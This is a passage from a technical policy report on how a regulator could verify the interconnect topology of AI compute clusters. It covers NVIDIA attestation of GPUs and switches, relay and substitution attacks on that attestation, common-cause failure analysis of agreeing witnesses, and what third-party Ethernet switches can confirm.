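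If a GPU sends a customer's model unencrypted over a link, the customer needs to know that the link ends at a genuine switch. This is presumably why NVIDIA's verifier for Protected PCIe checks the switches as well as the GPUs, and then checks how they connect. These checks are meant to protect a customer from the server's owner. A regulator would use the same evidence to catch an owner who hides equipment, so the checks may not cover everything the regulator wants.

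### How the Protected PCIe verifier works

The verifier is for a server with eight Hopper GPUs and four NVLink switches. Google Cloud's interface for this kind of attestation uses the same combination. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page gives the order of the checks, which can be summarized in seven steps.

1. The user starts the tool and chooses local or remote verification.
2. The tool counts the GPUs and switches.
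3. It confirms that each of them has the right confidential-computing settings.
4. It collects signed evidence from the GPUs and has it verified.
5. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
6. If the switches pass, it checks the topology.
7. It combines the results, sets the GPUs' "ready" state and reports to the user.

The order makes sense, because a list of connections is worth little until the verifier has established that genuine devices produced it.

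NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run of the tool. The tool finds eight GPUs and four switches, generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and ends by printing a table of five stages. The last stage is "Topology checks", and its result is "SUCCESS". This output reports that the checks passed but doesn't show how the GPUs are connected. The tool also writes detailed logs, and a regulator would want both those and the signed evidence itself.

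Version 2 of the tool makes that easier because the user can supply evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices on the spot, according to the version 2 edition of NVIDIA's *Architecture*. The regulator could send the nonces, have the operator return the signed evidence, and repeat the comparison on its own computer. This matters because the tool normally runs with administrator privileges on the server under inspection, and an operator who controls that server could alter the tool's output. Version 2 also applies one choice of verifier to both GPUs and switches, whereas version 1 let the user choose separately for each.

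### What the topology check compares

NVIDIA briefly describes the check as verifying that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration". The data fields in the results, which NVIDIA calls claims, are more informative. Version 3.0 of the claims has three fields about connections, all optional.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the GPU's "unique physical data interfaces" to NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists the switch's interfaces to GPUs and includes an identifier for the switch's own interface. Version 2.0 has none of these fields for either the GPU or the switch.

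The verifier therefore probably compares the GPUs' lists with the switches' lists. Each GPU should list the four switches that have just passed attestation, and each switch should list eight GPUs. Every GPU is joined to every switch, so each of the 8 × 4 = 32 pairs should appear in both a GPU's list and a switch's list. This is an inference from the fields, not NVIDIA's own description. A regulator can check it by reading the verifier's code in NVIDIA's public nvtrust repository. The regulator should also confirm that the identifiers come from the devices' signed reports, as seems probable, and not from unsigned driver software.

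The claims may be stronger evidence of which switches a GPU is connected to than of which GPUs a switch is connected to. A switch's claims have a field for its own identifier, which a verifier can match to an entry in a GPU's list, but a GPU's claims have no equivalent field. From the claims alone, a verifier could confirm that each of the four switches lists eight interfaces and that the lists agree, but it might need another identifier to show that those interfaces belong to the eight GPUs that signed reports.

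If all 64 entries are present and match, they give fairly good protection against a dishonest operator, who would have to falsify the reports of two devices to invent or hide a connection. If GPU 3 lists only switches A, B and C while switch D lists GPU 3, the regulator knows there is a discrepancy to explain, but not which device is wrong.

Agreement is much weaker evidence against a fault at NVIDIA. If the firmware in both products reported the layout that NVIDIA designed, without testing which links were live, all 64 entries would match even on a server with a dead link. Someone who stole the right NVIDIA signing keys could also forge matching entries.

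The fields also show only which GPU reaches which switch, not how many links connect the pair or how fast those links run. The eight GPUs and four switches are in one server, where the manufacturer has fixed most of the layout. A regulator is more likely to be asking whether this server connects to a hundred others. Those connections run through network cards, which the verifier doesn't examine.

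This mode has also had little independent testing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports tests on a single GPU and discusses the rest only conceptually. The server used had eight H100 GPUs, but its configuration didn't support the multi-GPU mode.

### Blackwell's shared switches

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs in confidential mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The paper describes a remote party verifying the whole arrangement using a signed report from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and an attestation report from the GPU, but no evidence from a switch.

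The omission matters because Blackwell servers can also share their switches among customers. The host of a server with eight B300 GPUs can divide them into groups of one, two, four or eight and give each group to a different confidential virtual machine. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) report what they call the first public test of this arrangement. Two GPUs in one group exchanged data over NVLink at 510 gigabytes per second, and separate customers could use the server at the same time.

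Yin and Wang also examined what a customer can verify. The evidence covers the virtual machine, the GPU's confidential mode and its ready state, and the customer can see some information about the health of the NVLink network. But the customer can't use signed evidence to check the Fabric Manager program that sets up the connections, its configuration, or the routing tables it writes into the switches. Yin and Wang had the B300 server for a limited time, and their performance figures come mostly from single runs. These limits matter less for this finding, because it concerns what the evidence contains and doesn't depend on precise measurement.

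The gap is probably worse for a regulator than for a customer. Eight GPUs on a B300 board have the same physical connections whether the host runs them as one group of eight or four groups of two. The routing tables determine which GPUs can exchange data at full speed. The host controls those tables, and in an inspection the operator being inspected controls the host. The signed evidence would therefore leave out a setting that the operator could change without changing any cables.

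Encrypting traffic between GPUs protects the customer's data even if the switches are untrustworthy. This removes much of the reason for the Hopper check, because the customer no longer needs to care what is between two GPUs. A regulator still needs to know how the GPUs are connected, and encryption doesn't provide that evidence. GPUs that encrypt traffic to each other must somehow agree on keys, and a signed record of which GPUs share keys would be good evidence of topology, but NVIDIA's published GPU claims have no field for such a record.

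### Vera Rubin and the problem of binding

Vera Rubin extends confidential computing, in which hardware protects a customer's work, from one server to a full rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin encrypts every bus in the rack, and argues that customers can now verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on a cloud company's contract.

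Showing that components belong together is harder than attesting each one, and NVIDIA's own engineers say so. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at the company, announced a June conference talk about extending it to Vera Rubin. Their abstract describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. They list difficulties they had met, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and the need to bind separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks. They present these as open problems for the industry to solve together.

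In a relay attack, an operator forwards a challenge meant for one device to another and returns the second device's answer. For example, an operator might alter a switch to hide one of its ports. When a regulator sends that switch a fresh nonce, the operator forwards the nonce to an unmodified switch of the same model in a storeroom and returns its signed reply. The reply passes every check because the signature is valid, the nonce is correct and the firmware hash matches NVIDIA's reference value, even though it did not come from the altered switch.

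An operator might exploit the same weakness by substituting parts, either presenting the CPU from one server with GPUs from another or replacing a genuine component after it has passed verification. Each report would still be accurate about the device that signed it. Seventy-two valid GPU reports show that 72 genuine GPUs responded, but not whether they were all in the same rack.

One remedy is to bind neighbouring devices together by having each sign something that only the other could have supplied. For example, two GPUs might exchange random numbers over NVLink, and each could sign the other's number together with its identity. The lists in the Hopper check may already do a simple version of this, because a switch in a storeroom whose messages are relayed should list the wrong GPUs, or none. A sophisticated relay could also forward the neighbours' messages, so binding makes the attack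 harder but does not rule it out. Any binding would need renewing after each repair, because technicians can replace Vera Rubin's switch trays while the rack runs.

The industry has started to standardise how the results of such checks are reported. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a common format for reporting on a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs together. A verifier would first establish that all the components form a single trust domain, which is meant to prevent substitution. The customer releases its secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. The draft deliberately doesn't model partial graphs of trust.

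A customer deciding whether to send a decryption key needs only a yes or no, but a regulator wants to know which GPU connects to which and how that compares with the operator's declaration. So even if NVIDIA and others solve the binding problem, their solution could give the regulator a reliable yes or no about a rack without showing how its GPUs are connected.

### Maps from network software

Operators have detailed maps of their networks because they need them to find bad cables and to place jobs on nearby GPUs. In an InfiniBand network, the subnet manager keeps such a map, and diagnostic programs can print the links. NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* includes sample output from one of these programs, ibdiagnet. One line of it lists a link between port 1 on a card in a machine named "r-ufm118" and port 35 of a switch identified by number. The program flagged this switch because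 cards from three different "rails" connect to it, when each rail is supposed to have its own switches.

This is the information missing from the signed measurements. But the sample is unsigned plain text, so anyone able to edit the file could delete a line. It is unconfirmed whether the subnet manager can sign the map it builds. A signature would have limited value anyway, because the operator runs the program. It would show that nobody had altered the map after the program produced it, but not that the program had received accurate information from every device.

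NVIDIA also sells a tool for checking cables against a plan. Users describe the intended network in a workbook, and for GB200 and GB300 systems, NVIDIA requires them to list each rack with its name, type and group number. The plan serves the same purpose as a reference value for firmware, but it comes from the company that built the cluster, while NVIDIA publishes the firmware values. An operator who wanted to hide a rack could leave it out of both the workbook and the declaration, and the two would match.

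Cloud companies provide network topology through software interfaces. NVIDIA's *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* lists NVIDIA's requirements for these interfaces. For each server, the interface must return a stable identifier for every switch between that server and the core of the network. For systems such as GB200 and Vera Rubin, it must also return the identifier of the NVLink domain, the group of GPUs that share one NVLink network. The stated purpose is to schedule and place jobs efficiently.

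The requirements don't mention a signature. They also allow a "switch" in the interface to be either a physical switch or a "logical connectivity domain", a grouping that the cloud company defines. One entry might therefore represent several machines, which is harmless for a customer who wants two servers close together but could mislead a regulator counting ports.

A regulator could check the operator's map against the devices' signed reports. If a card's report contained a serial number or other identifier that also appeared on the map, the regulator could confirm that the entry referred to a genuine card with approved firmware. It could repeat this for every card and switch that supports it, and find any entries that don't match a real device. It would still have to trust the operator about how the devices are connected and whether the map is complete.

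## How shared causes of error weaken two agreeing witnesses

Suppose that NVIDIA's GPUs and switches start producing signed reports of their connections. A regulator collects reports from both kinds of device in a cluster, and both match the operator's declaration. The switches' reports add less to the GPUs' reports if whatever makes a GPU's report wrong would often make a switch's report wrong too.

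### The arithmetic of agreement

Let p be the chance that a witness confirms a false declaration. If two witnesses err independently, the chance that both confirm it is p². With p = 0.01, a single witness would confirm one in 100 false declarations, and both would confirm one in 10,000.

Independence is a demanding condition, because learning that one witness is wrong must not change the odds that the other is. Engineers who design industrial safety systems have the same difficulty with backup equipment. Many of them use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. In this model, β (beta) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its partner. Adapted to two witnesses in a single inspection, the model gives

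chance that both confirm = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp is the chance that a shared cause misleads both witnesses. The squared term is the chance that they make separate mistakes that happen to coincide.

The table below uses p = 0.01. Its last column also assumes that one declaration in ten is false and that the witnesses always confirm a true one. These numbers are illustrative.

| β | Chance that both confirm a false declaration | Improvement over one witness | Chance that a declaration is false after both confirm it |
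|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times | 1 in 90,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 times | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9 times | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 2 times | 1 in 1,800 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | None | 1 in 900 |

Even a modest β removes most of the benefit of a second witness. At β = 0.1, nine errors in ten are still separate, but the second witness reduces the regulator's risk by a factor of 9 instead of 100. Shared causes then account for over 90 percent of the remaining risk.

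More witnesses of the same kind hardly help. At β = 0.1, a third witness lowers the chance of a false confirmation from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and a hundred witnesses would leave it there. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that in this model, a shared cause disables every backup in an industrial system at once, however many there are. So although 252 devices in a Vera Rubin rack can each return a signed report, they may give a regulator little more protection against an error at NVIDIA than two of them would.

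If reports from an NVIDIA switch and an NVIDIA GPU contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whatever β is. Shared causes of error therefore don't weaken disagreement as evidence the way they weaken agreement, so the regulator should still collect both reports.

β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of 37 questions that gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic units, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. The ranges also describe industrial equipment that fails by accident, so a regulator couldn't simply use one for a GPU and a switch.

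The checklists are more useful as a guide to what to look for. Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common property that exposes several components to it. In one of their examples, solids block a pipe connection shared by two pressure sensors. The blockage is the root cause and the shared connection is the coupling factor. Their list of coupling factors also includes shared design, software, maintenance staff and location. A report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also lists a common manufacturer among the similarities used to group components for this kind of analysis.

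A regulator would need different remedies for the root cause, a theft of NVIDIA's signing keys, and for the coupling between GPUs and switches. Better protection for the keys would make a theft less likely. Separate root keys for GPUs and switches would weaken the coupling, so a single theft would be less likely to compromise both.

### Programs written apart that failed together

Buying the switches from another company removes several coupling factors. But separate production doesn't guarantee independent errors, and the best-known evidence for this comes from software.

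In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method had attracted interest for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors, and predictions of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

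Twenty-seven students took part, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from a specification that Knight and Leveson had improved after an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that this screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked thoroughly.

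Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, a figure that follows from Knight and Leveson's test statistic. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

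Their tables also allow a rough estimate of β. When one program failed on an input, the chance that any particular other program failed on it too was about 1.8 percent, while the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. In the beta-factor formula this corresponds to a β of just under 0.02, which is within the ranges in IEC 61508. But pairs of programs varied enormously. Irvine's version 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs on which Virginia's version 8 failed. A regulator comparing one model of GPU with one model of switch has a single pair, and can't tell from an average how likely those two are to fail together.

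Some of the students' shared failures came from the same gaps in their knowledge, although they hadn't copied from each other. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of the two cases. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which 82 faults were found before the programs were accepted and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*,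 answered that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that they could find no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They said a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of their critics took part, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

Their answer seems right on the statistics, but it doesn't remove the limits they had acknowledged from the start, that they used one small problem and that students wrote the programs. After analyzing the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce failures of this kind. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail.

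A second version still has some value. In Knight and Leveson's figures, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority of three. This is a 17-fold improvement, but independent failures would have given a roughly 600-fold improvement.

Two recent studies of programs written by AI found a similar pattern. One of them, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs in three languages, written by AI agents that used models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with an expected 115, and these shared failures occurred across different languages and agents. Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted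 for more than half of the original average. Some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs failed on the same inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27 percent of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent. If network equipment behaves at all similarly, a second supplier will help a regulator, but by less than the p² formula suggests.

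One source of shared error would be the regulator's definition of a connection, which every supplier would use. If the definition didn't say whether to count a cable that is plugged in but switched off, NVIDIA and another company might both leave it out, and their reports would agree.

### When an opponent chooses the fault

The beta-factor model covers failures that happen by chance, but a developer who is hiding racks will choose the fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, only about one random input in 800 made two or more programs fail. Someone who knew those inputs and wanted the programs to fail could have sent only those.

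The formula fails in the same way for a cluster. β is the fraction of accidental errors that come from a shared cause. If one stolen key could forge reports from both GPUs and switches, an opponent who had it would use it every time, even if key theft had caused only one past error in a thousand. The squared term is small because two separate accidents rarely affect the same inspection, but an opponent who can mislead each witness separately will mislead both about the same rack in the same inspection.

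Even p is of little use here, because the operator owns the equipment and can run NVIDIA's local verifier. It can test false evidence in private and submit it only once it passes. The chance of a false confirmation is then close to 1 if the operator has found a method that works and close to 0 if it hasn't. A regulator couldn't use a long record of clean inspections to tell which is the case.

### Causes that could affect every NVIDIA device

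Even if a regulator can't estimate the odds of deception, it can list the ways several witnesses might be wrong together. The table groups these ways by what the witnesses share. Its last column gives a judgement about a cluster with NVIDIA GPUs and another company's switches.

| Shared cause | What the witnesses have in common | Would another company's switches help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | A key, or the company that stores the keys | Yes, if that company issues its own certificates |
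| Flaw in firmware or hardware | Code, chips or design habits | Partly |
| Wrong reference value | The publisher of the correct measurements | Yes, if that company publishes its own |
| Commercial interest | Customers who want larger clusters | Partly, since each company must give way separately |
| Legal compulsion | A government that can give orders to the supplier | Only if that government can't compel the other company |
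| Unclear definition | The regulator's instructions | No |
| Operator interference | Staff, passwords and the building | No |

NVIDIA has had signing credentials stolen before. In early 2022, an extortion group called LAPSUS$ broke into the company and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. NVIDIA confirmed that the intruders took employees' passwords and some proprietary information, but didn't confirm the amount, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The group then published about 20 gigabytes. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that the files included two certificates for signing drivers and other programs so that a computer can confirm they come from NVIDIA.

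Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers. TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware* described how criminals soon used the two certificates to sign malware, including backdoors and programs for controlling other people's computers. A security consultant told ITPro, in *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), that the certificates were still a risk and that Microsoft should soon add them to its revocation list.

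These certificates were for software, not for identifying GPUs or switches, so their theft isn't evidence that anyone can forge attestation reports. It does show that an expiry date gives no protection if the checker ignores it. If someone stole an attestation key, a regulator would depend on NVIDIA to notice the theft and revoke the key, and the thief could use it until then.

Attestation can also fail without a theft from the manufacturer, since researchers have defeated hardware attestation in commercial products.

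If a GPU and a switch share firmware code, a flaw in that code could make both give the same wrong answer. A regulator would need to ask NVIDIA how much code the two share. Hardware can fail this way too, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system with two backups. Their own results suggest that removing shared code wouldn't be enough, because people who work separately on the same difficult problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

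A wrong reference value resembles another of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples, in which both pressure sensors work but are miscalibrated, so they give the same wrong reading. If NVIDIA published a hash with a typing error, it would match no real firmware, devices with genuine firmware would fail, and someone would complain within hours. An error that lets through devices that should fail is much harder to notice. If NVIDIA accidentally left a value for the switch tray out of its list, verifiers that follow its instructions would skip that check without raising an alarm.

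NVIDIA sells more when its customers build larger clusters, so a rule limiting cluster size would cost it money. The company could protect those sales by moving slowly or by interpreting narrowly what its devices should sign for, and it might well have ordinary engineering reasons for both. It is unlikely to forge signatures, at least at first. Other switch companies would face some of the same commercial pressure.

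Legal compulsion differs from the other causes because it can succeed even if NVIDIA has both good security and good intentions. A government that ordered NVIDIA to approve altered firmware would get a valid signature and a matching reference value, and could forbid the company to disclose the order. Some governments already distrust NVIDIA for similar reasons.

### Counting the parties that must fail

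When an opponent is trying to cheat, a regulator can replace the probability with the smallest number of separate parties the opponent would have to corrupt or deceive for every witness to confirm a false declaration. The method below is this report's own analysis, not an established standard.

1. State the false declaration precisely, for example "no cable joins these eight racks to any others".
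2. For each witness that could contradict it, list the parties whose corruption, theft or error would make the witness confirm it.
3. Treat parties as one if a single owner or authority can direct them all.
4. Find the smallest group of parties that covers every witness.

The count excludes the operator, which is the suspect and needs no persuading, and the regulator, since corrupt inspectors would defeat any arrangement. Stealing two keys from NVIDIA adds only one to the count, because it means breaking into only one company. The table applies this method to the eight-rack declaration.

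| Cluster | Parties to corrupt or deceive, besides the operator | Count |
|---|---|---|
| All NVIDIA, with the signed evidence that NVIDIA documents today | None | 0 |
| All NVIDIA, if every device signed for its connections | NVIDIA | 1 |
| NVIDIA GPUs and network cards with another company's switches, if every device signed for its connections | NVIDIA and the switch company | 2 |
| The same mixed cluster, if the operator can alter what the switches sign | NVIDIA | 1 |
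| The same mixed cluster, if one government can compel both companies | That government | 1 |

With today's evidence, the operator can leave racks out of its map without anyone else's help, because the documented measurements don't include links between racks. Replacing NVIDIA's switches with another company's wouldn't change this unless the new switches provided evidence of their connections that the operator couldn't alter.

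Once devices sign for their connections, a second supplier raises the number of companies needed to produce a false confirmation from one to two. The regulator could easily lose this gain through its own procedures. If it sent both companies' evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service and accepted the result, NVIDIA alone could again produce a false confirmation. The same would happen if the other company's switches carried certificates from NVIDIA. Two brands of switch that contain the same company's chip may also share some faults, and for those faults they would count as one party.

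The number of suppliers an opponent must corrupt also depends on how the regulator treats disagreement. With three independent suppliers, the opponent has to corrupt all three if the regulator requires them all to agree, but only two if agreement between any two is enough. The stricter rule is safer against deception, but it lets a single supplier block an honest operator, whether through a bug or on purpose. A regulator might respond to a disagreement by sending an inspector, without treating it as proof of a violation.

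Counting the parties doesn't show how hard each one is to corrupt. Bribing one technician at a small switch company may be far easier than compromising NVIDIA's root key. But if all witnesses must agree, adding a weak second supplier can't make deception easier, because the opponent still has to compromise NVIDIA. The second supplier also adds more people who might refuse to take part or report what they were asked to do.

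## What Ethernet switches from other companies can confirm

A second supplier is easiest to find for the Ethernet switches that connect racks to one another. Arista and Cisco, two American network companies, sell these switches for clusters of NVIDIA GPUs, as does Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer that supplies many cloud companies. A leaf switch is cabled directly to a server's network card, so it is well placed to provide evidence of how servers are connected. What it can confirm depends on which of its records are its own measurements and which are copies of messages from the card or server.

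### What a leaf switch observes and what it repeats

Ethernet devices identify themselves to their neighbours using the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), an industry standard. A device using LLDP periodically sends information about itself, such as its capabilities and management address, according to Extreme Networks' *Understanding Neighbor Discovery*. Arista's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol* describes how the receiving switch stores each valid announcement in a database that management software can read. In an ordinary data centre, this database probably gives a good map of the wiring, but the switch only copies the names that devices announce. Standard LLDP announcements carry no signature, and an operator who controls a server can usually change what it announces.

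| Record | Where the switch gets it | What it shows | How an operator could mislead a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link up or down | Measures the signal on the port | A live device is at the other end | Unplug the cable before the inspection |
| Link speed | Runs the link at that speed | The most the link can carry as now configured | Set a lower speed for the inspection |
| Traffic counts | Counts packets and bytes | How heavily someone used the link | Keep the link quiet for a while |
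| Hardware addresses | Reads them from arriving packets | Some device used that address | Change the address in software |
| Neighbour's name and port | Copies them from LLDP announcements | What the neighbour announced | Change the announcement |

The switch itself measures a link's state, speed and traffic, so a server can't alter those records by sending false messages. The switch can confirm that it received addresses and names, but not that they are correct. An operator who controls the switch's software could falsify any row of the table.

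Arista also notes that LLDP can discover only one device per port. If an operator connected two servers to a leaf switch port through a small undeclared switch, the leaf switch would list at most one neighbour on that port. Its table of hardware addresses might show both servers, unless the small switch disguised their addresses. The two servers would also have to share the capacity of one link.

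Traffic counts allow a further check, though this is analysis and not an established inspection method. Networks for GPU traffic are usually set up to avoid dropping packets, so the bytes entering a leaf switch should roughly equal the bytes leaving it. If an operator deleted a busy port from the records, the totals for the remaining ports would no longer balance. The regulator could also compare the bytes an NVIDIA card sent with the bytes the switch received from it, which would test one company's counter against another's.

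### Counting ports in a real cluster

Cisco (2025) published the plans of its own AI clusters, in which its Nexus switches connect servers that contain NVIDIA H100 and H200 GPUs. The smaller cluster has 32 servers, each with eight GPUs and eight 400-gigabit ports for traffic between GPUs. Port 1 on each server connects to the first leaf switch, port 2 to the second, and so on. Each of the eight leaf switches therefore has 32 cables to servers, and it has another 32 to four spine switches.

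All 768 ports in this network, 64 on each of 12 switches, are in use. Cables from the servers occupy 256 of them, and 256 cables between leaf and spine switches occupy the other 512, with one port at each end. To attach more GPUs, the operator would have to unplug a cable or split a port into several slower ones, and either would change the port records of a declared switch.

Cisco's larger cluster joins two of these units, with 512 GPUs, 16 leaf switches and eight spine switches. Each leaf switch still has 32 cables to GPUs and 32 to spine switches. Cisco's port counts imply that each leaf switch has eight cables to each of four spine switches in the small cluster, and four cables to each of eight spine switches in the large one. A regulator that only counted the ports in use on leaf switches couldn't distinguish a complete 256-GPU cluster from half of a 512-GPU cluster. It would also need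 to know which spine switches the cables reached, and to get records from those switches.

A cable between two switches has no NVIDIA device at either end, and NVIDIA's cards provide direct evidence only of the leaf switch they are attached to. These cables may therefore be an exception to the earlier claim that an opponent must corrupt two companies when a cluster has NVIDIA GPUs and another company's switches. To hide a cable between a leaf switch and an undeclared spine switch, the operator might only need to corrupt the switch company. If the leaf and spine switches came from different companies, the operator would again have to corrupt two companies to hide such a cable.

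Traffic counts can also make a cluster look smaller than it is. Cisco measured an average of 391 gigabits per second through a 400-gigabit port, so a counter easily shows whether a link is busy. But Cisco's jobs fit within a single 256-GPU unit, and their traffic doesn't need to pass through the spine switches. A regulator looking only at the spine counters might conclude that the two halves of the 512-GPU cluster were separate, even though the cables could join them at full speed whenever Cisco started a larger job.

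Each server has four more ports, two for storage and two for the front-end network that connects users. Cisco merged these networks into one that has its own leaf and spine switches. The four ports run at 100 gigabits per second each, which gives a server 400 gigabits per second in total, an eighth of what it has for traffic between GPUs. Two clusters with separate GPU networks might share a front-end network like this one, and it could serve as the slow bridge that O'Gara and colleagues warned about. So the regulator needs records from every network a server is attached to, including those that normally carry no GPU traffic.

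Cisco's management program, Nexus Dashboard, collects much of this in one place. It draws the topology and shows each link's traffic, pause frames (requests to stop sending briefly) and packets marked to signal congestion. Because it runs on the operator's management servers, a regulator would do better to collect the records directly from each switch.

### How a switch signs for its own integrity

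Other companies' switches can produce a signed record of the software they run, much as NVIDIA's switch tray does. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe how to do this on network equipment that contains a TPM, the security chip described earlier. Fedorkow works for Juniper and Voit for Cisco, so switch makers other than NVIDIA helped write it. The IETF published it for information, not as a standard that manufacturers must meet.

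*A YANG Data Model for Challenge-Response-Based Remote Attestation (CHARRA) Procedures* (Bhandari, Voit and colleagues, 2024) defines the commands for requesting the TPM's signed evidence, so a regulator could in principle use one program to collect it from several brands of switch.

An Ethernet switch from another company gives a regulator an endorser other than NVIDIA, if the switch's maker itself certifies the TPM's key and publishes the correct hashes.

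But Fedorkow and colleagues define their subject as the integrity of the firmware and software installed on a device. A neighbour table falls outside that definition because it is data that the software gathers after startup, and it changes whenever someone moves a cable. It is unclear whether any current switch also signs its neighbour table, so a regulator would have to ask each manufacturer. Without such a signature, the regulator would have to request the table and rely on the switch's software to answer correctly, and would face the same risk of a relayed request as with NVIDIA's switches.

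Signing the table would prevent anyone from altering it afterwards, but the names in it would still be copied from unsigned announcements. Another standard, IEEE 802.1X, is stronger because it lets a switch require proof of identity, such as a certificate, before accepting traffic from a device. A signed log of those checks would be good evidence of what was attached to each port. However, if the device were a ConnectX card with only an NVIDIA certificate, the switch company would be vouching for which port the card was on, but NVIDIA would again be vouching for the card's identity.

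### The NVL72 rack as an Ethernet switch sees it

In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, most of the connections never reach an Ethernet switch. Tom's Hardware lists 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU, and 1.6 terabits per second for the ConnectX-9 cards that serve it. The first figure is in bytes and counts both directions, while the second is in bits and counts one. Dividing by eight converts the cards' figure to 0.2 terabytes per second each way, or 0.4 in both directions together. For the whole rack of 72 GPUs:

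NVLink: 72 × 3.6 = 259.2 terabytes per second

Network cards: 72 × 0.4 = 28.8 terabytes per second

NVLink's share: 259.2 ÷ (259.2 + 28.8) = 90 percent

NVIDIA's current specification lists the lower NVLink figure of 3 terabytes per second and includes the BlueField-4 units in the total bandwidth out of the rack, but neither change makes much difference.

| Figures used | NVLink, TB/s per rack | Out of the rack, TB/s | NVLink's share |
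|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier NVLink figure, ConnectX-9 cards only | 259 | 29 | 90% |
| Current NVLink figure, ConnectX-9 cards only | 216 | 29 | 88% |
| Current NVLink figure, with BlueField-4 | 216 | 32 | 87% |

Nearly nine tenths of the capacity is therefore on links with NVIDIA hardware at both ends, and Ethernet switches from other companies provide no evidence about those links.

The regulator probably loses less than this share suggests. The manufacturer fixes most of the layout inside a rack, and the rules discussed earlier depend more on how many racks work together. That information is in the remaining tenth, which passes through the Ethernet switches. If an NVLink network spanned several racks, the regulator could lose that information too, because GPUs in separate racks could exchange data without using those switches.

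The switches also can't count GPUs. A full NVL72 rack has 144 ConnectX-9 cards, two for each GPU, so a regulator might estimate the number of GPUs by halving the number of active links. An operator could make this estimate too low by plugging in only half of the cards. NVIDIA's NCCL library can move data over NVLink from one GPU to a card beside another GPU, so all 72 GPUs could still take part in a training run, with less bandwidth out of the rack. The leaf switches would show 72 links, the number expected for 36 GPUs.

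Another reason to ask about missing links is that the ConnectX-9 works with both Ethernet and InfiniBand. If a regulator finds only 100 of a rack's 144 cards on the Ethernet switches, the other 44 may be unplugged or on an InfiniBand network that the operator has not declared.

### How often another company supplies the switches

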